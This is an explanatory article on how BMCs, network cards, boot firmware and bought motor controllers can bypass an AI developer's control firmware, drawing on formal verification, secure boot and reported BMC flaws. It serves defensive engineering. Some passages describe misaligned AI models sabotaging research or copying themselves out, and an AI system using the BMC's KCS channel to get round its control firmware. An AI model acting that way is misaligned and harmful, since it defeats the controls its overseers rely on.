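# How separately sourced hardware can bypass an AI developer's control firmware

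## What control firmware does and what it rests on

Control firmware is low-level software, written by an AI system's developer, that limits, logs or stops what the system does. It may cap a robot's speed, block a model's outgoing network connections, record every command, or end a job when an operator orders it. Developers put limits at this level because the model's output has to pass through the low-level code, so the limits do not depend on how the model responds to a prompt.

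A modern computer contains many processors besides the one that runs the developer's control firmware. Other firms make them and write their software, and some of these processors can act on the machine without involving the developer's code. A developer who relies on control firmware alone is therefore assuming that the other processors won't bypass it, and that assumption can be wrong even if the firmware has no bugs.

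Firmware is software that provides low-level control of a device's hardware and stays in the device's memory when the power is off. According to *How Do You Protect Firmware from Attacks?* (2018), a notice from the US standards agency NIST, almost all electronic devices contain firmware, and much of it is permanent or never updated during the device's life.

### A rented server and a warehouse robot

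Suppose an AI developer rents a server from a data-centre company. The developer's control firmware runs on the main processor, the general-purpose chip that also runs the operating system and usually comes from Intel or AMD. The server also contains accelerators, chips from NVIDIA or a competitor that do the heavy arithmetic of AI models. The server's manufacturer supplies the boot firmware, which starts the machine before the operating system loads and is often based on code from a specialist firm.

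The server board also carries a baseboard management controller (BMC), a small separate computer that lets administrators manage the server even when it is switched off. The BMC comes with the server, though its firmware may come from another company. The *BMC Server Management Feature Guide* (2022) from Supermicro, a large server manufacturer, lists temperature and voltage readings, boot-firmware upgrades and remote debugging among the BMC's uses, and warns that it has its own operating system and network stack. The US National Security Agency describes BMC firmware as highly privileged.

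The server's network card is a data processing unit (DPU), which has its own processors and operating system and handles traffic, storage and security tasks for the server. NVIDIA's *Introduction* to its BlueField model describes a fast network interface combined with programmable processor cores. According to NVIDIA, in the card's default mode all network communication to the server first passes through a virtual switch controlled by those cores. The data centre and server administrators manage the card, and if the developer rents the server, they are probably the landlord's staff. NVIDIA also offers a mode in which the cores halt and the server has full control of the card's network functions. The card's configuration therefore determines whether a second computer sits between the developer's code and the network, and a renter may have no say in that configuration.

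The warehouse robot is a wheeled machine that carries shelves among human workers. Its developer wrote the control firmware, which compares each motion command with a speed limit and a map of forbidden areas, and bought the rest of the electronics:

- The computer board, from a maker of embedded computers, runs the developer's code and has boot firmware of its own.
- The radio module, from a wireless company, connects the robot to the warehouse network and brings in its tasks and software updates.
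- The motor controllers, from a manufacturer of electric drives, turn a commanded speed into current for the wheels. They do this with firmware that the robot's developer has probably never read.

Both machines are imaginary, but real platforms also often combine devices from several manufacturers, as TechTarget, a trade publication, points out. Even a hard-disk controller may have its own microcontroller and firmware. The firmware that starts a computer is only one of several firmware images inside it, according to *Platform Firmware Resiliency*, a guide to securing the boot process.

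### Layers, the platform and the trusted computing base

Engineers usually describe such machines in layers. A layer is a group of parts that does one kind of job and uses the layer below through an agreed interface, regardless of how that lower layer works inside. *From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the safety of robots and other AI systems that act physically, uses four layers. The lowest is physical interaction, which covers sensors, actuators, power supply and low-level communication. The second contains the operating system, drivers and communication software, the third contains the algorithms that perceive and decide, and the top layer contains the cloud services that train models and send updates. The boundaries between layers are logical and need not match the divisions between physical parts. The survey calls the physical layer the last line of defence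 against physical harm. On the warehouse robot, the motor controllers belong to that layer and the control firmware runs above it, so the last line of defence is in parts the developer bought.

The platform is the hardware, and the firmware delivered with it, on which the developer's software runs. *Protection Profile for General-Purpose Computing Platforms* (2026), a set of security evaluation requirements from the US National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP), lists host processors, graphics processors, network and storage controllers, management controllers, boot firmware and the power supply among a platform's typical components. On servers, it expressly includes a BMC that updates platform firmware. It excludes operating systems and applications, which it calls tenant software. Under this definition, the developer's control firmware on the rented server is tenant software, even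 if its author considers it low-level, so an evaluation of the platform would not cover it. The developer's own review may well examine the control firmware but not the platform.

Computer manufacturers and component suppliers do most of the work of protecting a platform. *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines* (Regenscheid, 2018), the technical guide NIST announced in its notice, addresses them because they can build in the protection mechanisms. Administrators and users can use the guide to help decide what to buy.

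A system's trusted computing base is every part whose failure could break its security policy, whether or not anyone chose to trust that part. Which parts belong to it depends on the policy. The *trusted computing base (TCB)* entry in NIST's security glossary gives a narrower-sounding definition, the totality of protection mechanisms in hardware, firmware and software that together enforce the policy. A developer could read that as covering only parts with a protective job, so the wider definition seems safer. For example, a motor controller's job is to turn wheels, but if the policy requires a robot to stay below walking pace near people, a fault in the controller can break the policy, so the controller belongs to the base.

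The base also changes with the policy. *Requirements and Technology for Computer Security* points out that trust is always for a particular purpose, and a system that deserves it for one purpose may not for another. If the policy requires logging every task the robot receives, the base loses the motor controllers and gains the storage chip.

### What a control needs in order to hold

Computer scientists set out the requirements for such a control more than fifty years ago. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, reported the work of a panel for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. The panel's proposal was the reference monitor, a mechanism that compares every request a program makes, whether for data, for a device or for another program, with a list of what that program may do. Anderson attached three requirements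 to it:

- The system must always invoke it.
- It must be tamper-proof.
- It must be small enough for people to analyse and test it completely.

Because the check must always be invoked, Anderson concluded that any program that has to run with it suspended becomes part of the security apparatus, and must also be tamper-proof and small enough to verify. His example was the operating system GCOS III. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but most of the operating system ran without that confinement, even when working on a user's behalf. Even if the operating system counted as the monitor, it was far too large to analyze completely, at 200,000 to 300,000 instructions with its supporting software. In a machine of mixed origin, a BMC that can act without the developer's check raises the same difficulty, and the requirement is not met unless the BMC's firmware gets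 the same scrutiny as the control firmware.

Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), used the term "complete mediation" for the requirement that a system check every access to every object for authority. They applied it not only to normal operation but also to initialization, recovery, shutdown and maintenance. Boot firmware and management controllers do much of their work during these four phases, when the developer's code may not be running.

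One of Saltzer and Schroeder's own examples shows how a check on "every" access can cover fewer accesses than it seems to. A hardware register holds the lowest address that a program may use and the size of its memory area, and extra circuitry compares each of the processor's memory references with those limits. This works for the processor, but a device that reaches memory by another path bypasses the circuitry. Saltzer and Schroeder warned that concentrating narrowly on protection mechanisms, especially those that are logically impossible to defeat, may lead to false confidence in the system as a whole. They also offered their principles as warnings, not absolute rules, so a gap in mediation does not by itself prove a machine unsafe, but someone must examine the gap closely and account for any trouble it could cause.

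### Three claims inside one assumption

A developer who relies on control firmware alone is making three claims about the machine, usually without spelling them out:

1. Every action that matters passes through the firmware.
2. Nothing else can change the firmware or its data.
3. The parts beneath the firmware behave as specified.

Claims 1 and 2 restate Anderson's requirements that the mechanism always be invoked and be tamper-proof. He took claim 3 for granted. His model assumed properly operating or fault-tolerant hardware, and he wrote that hardware failures had generally had little effect on security, apart from a few isolated incidents. The list omits his requirement that the mechanism be small and verifiable because a developer can largely meet it alone, by keeping the code short and checking it thoroughly. The three claims are mostly about parts that others supply, so each can be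 false even if the firmware has no bugs.

Control firmware depends first on every action passing through it. The US cybersecurity agency CISA (2023) notes that BMCs operate separately from the operating system, even when the system is shut down. An administrator can use one to restart the rented server without running any of the developer's code. The DPU has its own processors and network connection, so in principle it can send traffic that never existed on the main processor, and even a perfect filter there would miss it. On the robot, much depends on whether the motor controllers accept commands from anywhere else, perhaps a service connector for technicians or a shared cable on which the radio module can also transmit.

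When the claim that nothing else can change the firmware or its data fails, the failure is harder to notice. A speed limit is a number in memory. If another part changes that number from one metre a second to ten, the firmware will enforce ten, even if its code is correct. On a server where the BMC can upgrade the boot firmware, a part outside the developer's control can replace code that runs before the developer's does. Some devices also have direct memory access (DMA), which lets them read or write main memory without the processor handling each transfer. On the robot, the radio module carries the updates that replace the control firmware itself. According to ATIS's *trusted computing base (TCB)* entry in a telecommunications glossary, enforcement depends on the correctness of the mechanisms, their protection, and the correct input of parameters related to the policy.

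Control firmware, like other software, has only limited means of checking the chips it runs on, because its checks run on those same chips. Even if the firmware correctly commands a robot to move at one metre a second, the robot will go too fast if its motor controller drives the wheels at three. Bought parts can also depend on one another. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft about defending AI systems against the most capable states, notes that memory isolation and code verification on NVIDIA's Blackwell accelerators rely on a trusted execution environment (TEE) in the main processor, a hardware-protected area meant to keep code and data safe even from the machine's own operating system. A weakness in one company's processor could therefore undo a protection on another company's accelerator.

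Formal evaluation of the platform is of limited help here because it assumes part of what the developer needs to establish. The NIAP profile assumes that hardware components are non-hostile and uncompromised when the platform is assembled, and that the people who develop and build it are not hostile. It also assumes that roots of trust, the components from which a machine's other integrity checks start, contain nothing malicious, "as their integrity cannot be verified". Any evaluation needs some starting assumptions, and these are reasonable, but they mean that a successful evaluation does not prove that the parts behave as specified.

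### Accident, exploited flaw and deliberate alteration

Any of the three claims can fail by accident, through an exploited flaw, or through deliberate alteration. An accident might be a component wearing out or a technician loading the wrong settings. An exploited flaw is an honest mistake that someone else later finds and uses. *Actively exploited vulnerability gives extraordinary control over server fleets* (Goodin, 2025) reports CISA's warning about such a flaw in AMI's MegaRAC, a widely used package of BMC firmware. The flaw had the highest possible severity rating and could give attackers complete control over thousands of servers. The management interface was the boundary that failed, and the false assumption was that only administrators could use it.

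Insiders as well as outside attackers could exploit a flaw. Thiergart and colleagues count misaligned AI models, which might sabotage research or copy themselves out of the developer's systems, as a distinct form of insider threat, though their draft leaves specific defences against them to later revisions. This threat is a particular problem for control firmware, because the AI model that the firmware is meant to limit could itself be looking for a way around it.

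Deliberate alteration means that someone changes a part at the factory, in transit or through an update so that it will misbehave. Anderson described this risk in 1972, warning that a malicious user could activate a "trap door" in the hardware or software underneath a secure application to suspend the security controls.

The effect on the machine may be the same in all these cases. Feng and colleagues argue that random faults and deliberate acts often have the same consequences in physical AI systems, although safety engineering traditionally deals with the first and security engineering with the second. For example, a hostile laser pulse and an unlucky reflection can cause the same perception failure in lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light.

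The cause of a failure still matters for judging evidence. Ten thousand hours of trouble-free driving by the warehouse robot would be real evidence about accidents, weak evidence about a flaw that nobody has yet tried to find, and almost no evidence about an alteration designed to stay dormant until a chosen moment. Anderson complained that the designers of his day had assumed a benign environment, so their controls were meant only to contain accidents and errors. Saltzer and Schroeder went further by defining protection to exclude features that only prevent mistakes.

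## Why a correct control does not bind the whole machine

A proof or a thorough test can show that control firmware does what its developer intended, but the result is conditional because the firmware shares memory, cables and settings with parts from other suppliers. Computer scientists handle such conditions with assume-guarantee reasoning. For each component, they state an assumption, A, about how its environment (everything outside the component that can affect it) behaves, and a guarantee, G, about what the component will do. The developer then shows that the component meets G as long as the environment meets A.

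If the environment violates A, the proof is still valid but no longer applies. *A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets* (McLean, 1994) describes a version of this by the computer scientists Martin Abadi and Leslie Lamport. Their specification of a component includes every run in which it behaves as required and every run in which its environment violates the restrictions on its inputs. A speed limiter could therefore drive a robot into a wall after such a violation and still satisfy its specification.

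### One write from a service port

On the warehouse robot, the planning software requests a speed, and the control firmware writes either that speed or 0.25 m/s, whichever is lower, to a speed setting in the motor controller. A request for 2 m/s therefore becomes 0.25 m/s. If the setting starts at zero, "the speed setting is at most 0.25 m/s" is an invariant of the firmware alone, meaning it is true at the start and every step the firmware takes keeps it true.

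The purchased motor controller also accepts settings from a service port, which technicians use to test the wheels. A single write of 1.5 m/s through that port raises the speed setting to six times the limit. The firmware has made no error, and a million test requests would have found none. The design fails at the motor controller's input because it wrongly assumes that only the firmware writes to it. In terms of Anderson's reference monitor, the service port would be a path on which the system never invokes the check.

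Programs that run in parallel have the same problem. Course slides from Data61, part of the Australian research agency CSIRO, give the example of a program that starts with x = 0, copies x into y, and then adds 1 to x. Run alone, it ends with x = 1 and y = 0. If a second program sets x to 4 while the first is running, the proof of that result fails, even though the first program hasn't changed.

Rely-guarantee reasoning, which Cliff Jones originated in 1981, is a form of assume-guarantee reasoning for this situation. His *Tentative Steps Toward a Development Method for Interfering Programs* deals with programs that interfere through shared storage or messages. The method adds two conditions to the usual statements of what is true before and after a program runs. The rely condition describes the changes the environment may make, and the guarantee condition describes the changes the program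 may make. Both conditions relate the state before a step to the state after it.

For the firmware's invariant to survive, every step the environment can take must preserve it. Lecture slides from ANU, the Australian National University, call this property stability. For the robot, with s as the setting before a step and s′ as the setting after it, the condition is:

> For all s and s′: if s ≤ 0.25 and the environment can change s to s′, then s′ ≤ 0.25.

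The service port can change the setting from 0.25 to 1.5, so the condition fails. Technicians use the port only twice a year, but the condition covers every step the environment can take, however rare. The environment may still change the setting in some ways. For example, a service tool that could only slow the robot down would satisfy the condition.

The firmware could rewrite the setting at short intervals, say every 50 milliseconds. At 1.5 m/s the robot would travel at most 7.5 centimetres before the next correction, which may be tolerable. But the invariant would still be false during that interval, and a device that kept writing to the port could keep making it false. The developer would have to argue for a weaker claim about how long and how often the setting can be wrong, and would have to make a further assumption about how fast the port can write.

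Hayes (2016) explains that when several programs run together, the guarantee of each one has to lie within the rely condition of every other. However good the control firmware is, the robot's developer therefore still needs the motor controller's manufacturer to promise that no step of the controller, including one that starts at the service port, will take the setting above 0.25.

### Three ways to repair the robot

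If the developer removes the port, and it was the only other way to change the setting, the environment can no longer take the harmful step and the original proof applies to the machine. To know that it was the only other way, the developer needs a complete list of the controller's inputs, which the manufacturer can compile much more easily than a customer can. Technicians also lose a useful tool, so someone may later fit a replacement controller with the port intact. If the developer only switches the port off in a configuration menu, the proof holds only as long as nobody with access to that menu switches it back on.

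Another repair is to enforce the limit inside the motor controller, by applying min(setting, 0.25) to every write from every source. A write of 1.5 from the port then becomes 0.25. This is better than checking in the control firmware because every path goes through the motor controller, so the developer no longer needs a list of them. However, the proof now depends on the manufacturer's code, and the limit itself needs protection. If the controller stores the limit as an adjustable value that the port can change, a write from the port can raise it and cause the same failure.

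The developer could also leave the port alone and add an independent limit after the motor controller, such as a device that measures the wheels' speed and cuts the motor's power when they turn too fast. The setting could still reach 1.5, so the invariant could still be violated, but the device would prevent the wheels from exceeding a given speed for more than a given time, which is what matters to people near the robot. This is also the only one of these repairs that helps if the controller receives a setting of 0.25 and drives the wheels at 1.5 anyway. The developer has to accept a short period of excess speed while the device reacts. The device must also be inaccessible through the port and use its own sensor rather than readings from the motor controller.

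Removing the port is probably the cheapest repair, and it is adequate if the manufacturer will vouch for the list of inputs. Otherwise, the independent limit is safer because it depends least on what is inside the controller.

### What the seL4 proofs leave out

The seL4 microkernel is among the most formally scrutinized pieces of software. A microkernel is the small core of an operating system that runs with full privilege and keeps other programs apart. seL4's developers have machine-checked proofs that its C code behaves as specified, and on some processor architectures the proofs extend to the binary code that the processor runs. They also publish a list of what they have not proved, and seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* explains that list in plain language.

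The kernel's correctness proofs assume that the hardware has not been tampered with, behaves as the formal model predicts, and runs within its operating conditions. They also assume that the boot code has loaded the kernel properly and left it in a consistent initial state. The proofs therefore do not cover about 1,200 lines that a kernel programmer would usually count as part of the kernel, along with about 340 lines of assembly code in the ARM version.

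The assumption in seL4's proofs closest to the robot's case concerns direct memory access (DMA). The proofs assume that only the processor and its memory-management unit access memory directly, so any device with DMA must be absent or must not misbehave, for instance by overwriting the kernel. A network card that overwrote the kernel would be like the service port, a second way to change something that the proof assumes only one component can change. seL4's developers therefore require formal verification of the drivers for such devices if the proof is to carry over to the whole system.

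According to the list, the confidentiality proof, which concerns whether secrets can leak between programs, doesn't cover timing channels, where a program learns something from how long an operation takes. For one part of the reasoning about virtual memory, the developers had to work out the necessary conditions by hand. The prover can't confirm that they found them all, and they acknowledge that they could have made a mistake.

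The developers argue that publishing such a list strengthens the case for seL4, and I think they are right.

Because the assumptions are written down, someone who wants to trust the system can examine a few small, specific pieces instead of many thousands of lines of code. The list of assumptions has also become shorter. An earlier paper, *seL4*, listed a correct compiler among them. On architectures with binary verification, an automatic tool now checks the compiler's output against the C code, so nobody has to trust the compiler there.

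The prover enforces part of the list automatically. As a contributor explains in the forum thread *Which code is verified?*, it rejects the whole proof unless every function that the kernel calls has either a proof or an explicit assumption, so a programmer can't omit a function by accident. Hardware has no equivalent safeguard, because the prover doesn't check the finished machine. If a buyer installs seL4 on a board with an unexamined DMA device, the proof files are still valid and no error message appears. seL4's developers also caution that not every property is available on every platform and configuration, so a buyer has to check which proofs cover their machine.

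### Secure parts that leak when combined

An inspector can check whether the machine kept to the speed limit from a single run. If a recording of the setting contains any value above 0.25, the machine broke the limit. Abadi and Lamport's composition principle covers properties of this kind. An engineer can use it to work out from the specifications of the parts whether the whole machine will meet its own specification.

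Many secrecy properties are different because they depend on the whole set of possible runs. For example, a developer may want to ensure that nobody who watches a server's public output can learn anything about the secret data inside. A recording of one run can't establish this, because it doesn't show whether the same output could also have occurred with different secrets. McLean, who worked at the US Naval Research Laboratory, called such properties possibilistic and showed that the composition principle doesn't apply to them.

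A part can follow its specification and still leak a secret. Suppose a design permits any public output for any secret input. The design leaks nothing, because seeing an output doesn't rule out any secret. A supplier could then build a version that always copies the secret to the public output. The design permits everything this version does, but this version reveals the whole secret. A developer who checks only that a bought part stays within its permitted behaviour would miss the leak.

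Combining parts can also cause a leak. McLean analysed Daryl McCullough's example of two systems that process secret jobs. When a cancel command arrives, a system with no unfinished job may publicly report that there was nothing to cancel, and McLean supposed that it does so half the time. He also supposed that each system works too fast for a malicious program feeding it secret jobs to ever leave one unfinished. Each system alone then makes its report half the time whatever the malicious program does, so the report reveals nothing.

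An engineer now connects the two systems in a loop, so that each passes its finished jobs to the other. A job that enters the loop keeps circulating, and at any moment one of the systems is holding it. That system can't report that there was nothing to cancel, so the two reports never appear together. With no job in the loop, both reports appear a quarter of the time:

| Public reports | No secret job in the loop | A secret job in the loop |
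|---|---|---|
| Neither system reports | 25% | 50% |
| Only the first reports | 25% | 25% |
| Only the second reports | 25% | 25% |
| Both report | 25% | 0% |

The malicious program can therefore send a message to an outside observer by adding or withholding jobs. McLean put the capacity of this channel at about 0.17 bits per symbol, although the probabilities in the table give a figure closer to 0.16. At the lower rate, sending a 256-bit encryption key would take only about 1,600 symbols with ideal coding. The example is idealised, since it assumes that jobs pass between the systems instantly, but it shows that a machine built from two leak-free parts can still leak.

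McLean traced the problem to feedback. The properties he examined generally held when two systems ran side by side, or when one passed its output to the other and received nothing back, but many could fail in a feedback loop. One strong property, which he named separability, held even in a feedback loop, but it applies only to systems in which public events can't influence secret ones. That is a severe restriction on a rented server, where the main processor sends data to the network card and acts on the replies. For secrecy, then, a certificate for each component is weaker evidence than it appears, and someone has to analyse the combination as well.

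### What reading the source code can establish

A developer who reviews every line of the control firmware has reviewed its source code, but the processor runs an executable that a compiler produces from that code. Thompson's Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), shows that the two can differ in ways that reading the source would not reveal.

Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, described a compiler with two hidden behaviours. When it compiled the Unix login program, it added a password that only he knew. When it compiled a new copy of itself, it added both behaviours to the copy. He could then remove them from the compiler's source code, and they would still pass from one version to the next. The attack exploited the false assumption that compiling source code with no hidden behaviours produces an executable with none.

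According to Wheeler's *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2005), Thompson tried the altered compiler on another group at Bell Labs, and the group never detected it. Paul Karger and Roger Schell had already described the idea in 1974, in a security evaluation of the Multics operating system for the US Air Force. Thompson credited the idea to an "unknown Air Force document" that he could no longer find.

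Thompson concluded that "you can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself". He used a compiler as his example, but said he could equally have used an assembler, a loader or a processor's microcode, and that a malicious change would be harder to detect at lower levels. If he was right, a developer can establish very little by reviewing control firmware unless it also built the compiler and the processor, which hardly anyone does.

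David A. Wheeler, of the US Institute for Defense Analyses, gave the best-known reply. Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, set out a test that uses a second, unrelated compiler to check the suspect one. In the simplest case, where the suspect compiler is supposed to have compiled itself, the test has three steps:

1. Compile the suspect compiler's source code with the second compiler.
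2. Use the resulting program to compile the same source code again.
3. Compare the result, bit for bit, with the suspect compiler's executable.

The program from step 1 will look very different from the suspect executable because the second compiler produced it. If that compiler is sound, the program will still behave as the source code specifies, so its output in step 2 should match what a clean copy of the suspect compiler would have produced from the same source. An exact match in step 3 shows that the suspect executable corresponds to its source, while a hidden behaviour like Thompson's would cause a mismatch.

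Wheeler gave a formal proof of the method and tested it on four compilers, including the large, widely used GCC and a small, deliberately corrupted Lisp compiler. GCC matched exactly after he corrected how its build process recompiled its parts, and the test detected the corruption in the Lisp compiler.

The test needs a second compiler, which may contain faults or even malicious code as long as they don't affect this particular compilation. This is Wheeler's answer to the demand that people create everything themselves. To defeat the test, an attacker has to corrupt the second compiler in a matching way without knowing which one the defender will choose. The defender can also repeat the test with several compilers, and so spread the remaining trust over tools that are unlikely to share the same corruption.

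The method has limits that matter for machines of mixed origin. It shows that an executable corresponds to its source code, which may be malicious or mistaken. A mismatch doesn't reveal its cause, which may be innocent. In one of Wheeler's trials, a small C compiler gave inconsistent results because of uninitialised values. The tester also needs the source code of the compiler under test, and someone has to review that code.

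The difficulties are greater for physical chips. Microcode and boot firmware begin as software, so the method can cover them if their source is available. But a tester might need an electron microscope to compare two chips, and small manufacturing defects could make equivalent chips look different. Contracts may bar even chip designers from seeing how some parts of their design are implemented in silicon. A successful comparison would also apply only to the chip tested, so it couldn't rule out that someone altered another chip before delivery.

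On the warehouse robot, the method could give the developer good evidence about the compiler that builds the control firmware, but it would do nothing about the service port. The port isn't a hidden behaviour, and the motor controller's manual may well describe it.

### Who answers for each assumption

A sceptic could object that every proof has assumptions, so it is unfair to criticise a developer for relying on some. seL4's developers acknowledge that however far verification goes, there will always be a bottom level of assumptions about the physical world, which people have to validate by other means. For example, a cosmic ray that flips a bit in memory defeats both the proof and ordinary testing. If developers had to eliminate all assumptions before relying on a control, they could never rely on one.

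The objection is correct about assumptions in general, but it doesn't excuse the robot's developer. The proof that the setting stays below 0.25 assumes that nothing else raises it. If the developer had written that assumption down, an engineer could have asked the motor controller's manufacturer whether it was true, and the answer would have taken minutes. Because the assumption was never stated, nobody had the job of checking it.

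An assumption can be stated and still go unchecked if each party leaves the checking to another. In its safety case, a developer might assume that the bought components are non-hostile and cite the platform's successful evaluation under the NIAP profile, which starts from the same assumption. Both documents would then state the assumption without giving any evidence for it.

For the robot, a usable list would name someone to check each assumption and an event that calls for a new check:

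| Assumption | Who can check it | When to check again |
|---|---|---|
| Only the control firmware can raise the speed setting above 0.25 | The motor controller's manufacturer, who knows all its inputs | After any update to the controller |
| The wheels turn no faster than the setting | The robot's developer, by measuring them | After a change of motor, wheel or controller |
| No other device can change the limit in memory | The computer board's maker and the developer together | When anyone adds or replaces a device |
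| The executable matches the source code that the developer reviewed | The developer, by rebuilding it and testing the compiler | At each release |

Some entries on such a list will have no good answer, because a manufacturer may refuse to disclose its controller's inputs or may not know what a subcontractor's chip can do. The developer then knows which assumption lacks support and can choose a design that doesn't need it, such as one with the independent limit on wheel speed.

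## Management controllers and boot firmware

On the rented server, the developer's control firmware is among the last software to start. Programs from several other suppliers run first, and each can change what runs later.

The BMC starts first, as soon as the machine is connected to mains power, and it responds on the network before anyone presses the power button. In *Lights Out*, the security researcher HD Moore (2026) calls it "an always-on server attached to your server". Once the main power is on, the main processor runs the boot firmware, which sets up memory and devices and selects where to load an operating system from. If secure boot is on, the boot firmware checks the signature of the operating system's loader before running it. The operating system then loads and starts the developer's software.

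| Stage | Usual supplier | What it can change later |
|---|---|---|
| BMC starts | The server's manufacturer, often with another firm's code | The boot firmware, the choice of boot device, the power |
| Boot firmware runs | The server's manufacturer, often with another firm's code | The signature check, and the memory that the operating system will use |
| Secure boot checks the loader | Part of the boot firmware | Whether an altered loader can run |
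| Operating system loads | The landlord or the renter | The control firmware's files, memory and permissions |
| Control firmware starts | The AI developer | What the AI system does |

The server's network card probably goes through a similar sequence. Wei, Keown and Zimmer note in *Decoding UEFI Firmware* (2023) that manufacturers have also adopted UEFI, the standard that most server boot firmware follows, on data processing units (DPUs).

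On Dell servers, according to Moore, the baseboard management controller (BMC) presents virtual drives to the boot firmware, and the main processor runs programs from them before an operating system loads. Dell built this as a maintenance feature, but someone who takes over the BMC can use it to run programs before the control firmware starts.

### What secure boot checks

Secure boot relies on two lists stored with the boot firmware, one of signing keys to accept and one of programs to refuse. A publisher signs its loader with a private key, and the boot firmware uses the matching public key to confirm that the publisher signed the file. If anyone has changed even one byte since, the check fails and the loader doesn't run. The loader can then check the operating system's kernel in the same way, and the kernel can check its drivers.

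A valid signature shows who approved a program, but the program may still have flaws. In 2026, CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates vulnerability disclosure, reported that the security company ESET had found several old, vulnerable versions of shim, a small program that helps to start Linux. These versions still had valid signatures and were not on the list of programs to refuse, so they could run even on fully patched machines.

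The check is part of the boot firmware, so it gives no protection if someone has altered the boot firmware itself. Many servers have a separate chip or processor feature that verifies the boot firmware before it runs, but the developer then has to trust that component, which is also bought from a supplier.

The chain of signature checks may also end before it reaches an AI developer's control firmware. It normally covers the loader, the kernel and the drivers. If the control firmware runs as an ordinary program, the operating system checks its signature only if someone has configured it to.

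### What the BMC can do unseen

One BMC login gives an administrator control of the server's keyboard, screen and mouse, its power switch, its firmware updates and its choice of boot media, including a disk image supplied over the network. Data centres buy servers with BMCs because these powers let a technician repair a machine on another continent.

They also let an administrator bypass file permissions that allow only the developer to edit the control firmware. The operating system enforces these permissions only while it is running, so an administrator who starts the server from a different disk image can change files on the same disks without being restricted by them. Disk encryption helps, provided that the key isn't available to whatever system starts.

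The developer's monitoring software may miss actions taken through the baseboard management controller (BMC), because the BMC is a separate computer and the software runs on the main processor. The software detects only the effects of those actions, and many of them look ordinary. For example, a forced restart resembles a power cut, and a remote keyboard looks like one plugged into the machine. The BMC stores its own login records, which a renter may not be able to read.

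On some models, the BMC can also read and write part of the server's main memory. In 2019, researchers used this ability on HPE's iLO 4, a widely used BMC, to recover the NotPetya malware's encryption keys from a server the malware had locked. The recovery didn't rely on any program on the server. Moore notes that the operating system can't detect such access.

The developer's software can detect a gap in its logs, a new USB device or a changed boot order, and an alert developer would investigate all three. Checking the BMC itself is harder, because the firmware under suspicion reports its own version number. iLOBleed, malware that researchers found in HPE's BMCs in 2021, exploited this. When an administrator tried to upgrade the BMC's firmware, the malware simulated the upgrade and stayed in place. It also survived reinstallation of the server's operating system.

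Many servers also have an internal channel, known as KCS, through which the operating system can send commands to the BMC without a BMC password. Moore found that OpenBMC, open-source firmware that many manufacturers use, gives these commands administrator rights by default, including the right to create accounts and set passwords. A tenant with full control of the operating system could use this channel, and so could an AI system that had obtained the same control. The AI system could then bypass its control firmware without attacking it.

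### Two flaws in widely sold controllers

The AMI MegaRAC flaw, CVE-2024-54085, let a remote attacker bypass the login of the BMC's management interface. NVD, the US government's vulnerability database, lists MegaRAC SP-X versions 12 before 12.7 and 13 before 13.5 as affected. It also lists nine products from the storage company NetApp, although the faulty code was AMI's. An owner who searched an inventory for "AMI" could easily have missed the NetApp products.

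CISA added the flaw to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities on 25 June 2025 and set 16 July as the deadline to apply the supplier's mitigations or, if there were none, stop using the product. According to Moore, it was the first BMC flaw in the catalogue. The listing is good evidence that someone had used the flaw in a real attack, but it doesn't show how many servers were attacked or whether any of them ran AI systems.

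Supermicro's flaws were in a different safeguard, the check that a BMC makes on new firmware before installing it. Passing the check was supposed to show that an image had come from Supermicro unaltered. Researchers at NVIDIA had reported one way to defeat it, and Supermicro issued a fix. In 2025 Binarly, a firmware security company, found the fix incomplete and reported two further flaws, CVE-2025-7937 and CVE-2025-6198. Ars Technica's *Supermicro server motherboards can be infected with unremovable malware* quotes Binarly's Alex Matrosov as saying that his team examined the remaining code after the first patch and found "even worse security problems". He named AI data centres among the places with affected machines.

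Binarly sells firmware security products and has a commercial interest in the subject, but the sequence of events doesn't depend on how Binarly describes it. A data centre that installed the first fix the day it was released still had BMCs that could accept altered firmware.

### What Moore's survey counted

Moore presented the largest recent survey of BMCs at the Black Hat and DEF CON security conferences in August 2026. Press accounts give very different totals. TechSpot, a technology news site, reported more than 86,000 BMCs with management services open to the public internet. Kerner reported in Network World that about 51,000 devices answer IPMI, the older of the two main protocols for managing servers remotely. runZero's *Lights Out BMC Research*, a notice from the company Moore founded, lists eight affected product families but no counts, so Moore's slides are the best source for the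 numbers.

The totals differ mainly because they count different things. A BMC can expose a management web page to the internet without responding to IPMI requests.

| On the public internet | Number | Source |
|---|---|---|
| BMCs with any management service reachable | 82,455 (86,000 in the press) | Moore; TechSpot |
| Devices that answer IPMI | 50,945 | Moore |
| Devices that give out a password hash before login | 23,288 | Moore |
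| Devices that an attacker could enter without a password, counting the new flaws | 28,785 | Moore |

A password hash is a value computed from the password, which an attacker can use to test guesses without contacting the device again.

The figures are not exact. An earlier table in the same slides lists 83,659 BMCs but only 40,634 devices answering IPMI. TechSpot's figure of up to 75,000 internet-facing BMCs that leak hashes is hard to accept because it exceeds the number that answer IPMI. In July, *Researchers find 36,872 exposed server management interfaces* (Mitchell, 2026) reported a separate count by the research group Lava that was less than half of Moore's. The number is safely in the tens of thousands, but any more precise figure depends on the method.

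Moore also examined 130,448 devices on companies' internal networks, in data that Kerner says came from runZero's customers. Before the new research, an attacker could have entered 8.3% of them without a password. Counting the new flaws, the share was 29.2%. For devices exposed to the internet, the share rose from 2.0% to 22.9%, but more than a fifth of the hosts in Moore's total were decoys, fake devices that researchers set up to attract attackers. Without the decoys, the internet figure would be about 29%, roughly the same as for companies' internal controllers.

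The survey didn't estimate how many of the exposed controllers had been attacked. Most of Moore's 123 confirmed findings require a valid login. Kerner quotes him as saying that an attacker can now go from no access to control of the server's operating system on most IPMI devices. Moore is more cautious in his slides, where he describes gaining administrator rights on the BMC as achievable by combining flaws, changing its firmware as tough, and reaching the server itself as tougher still.

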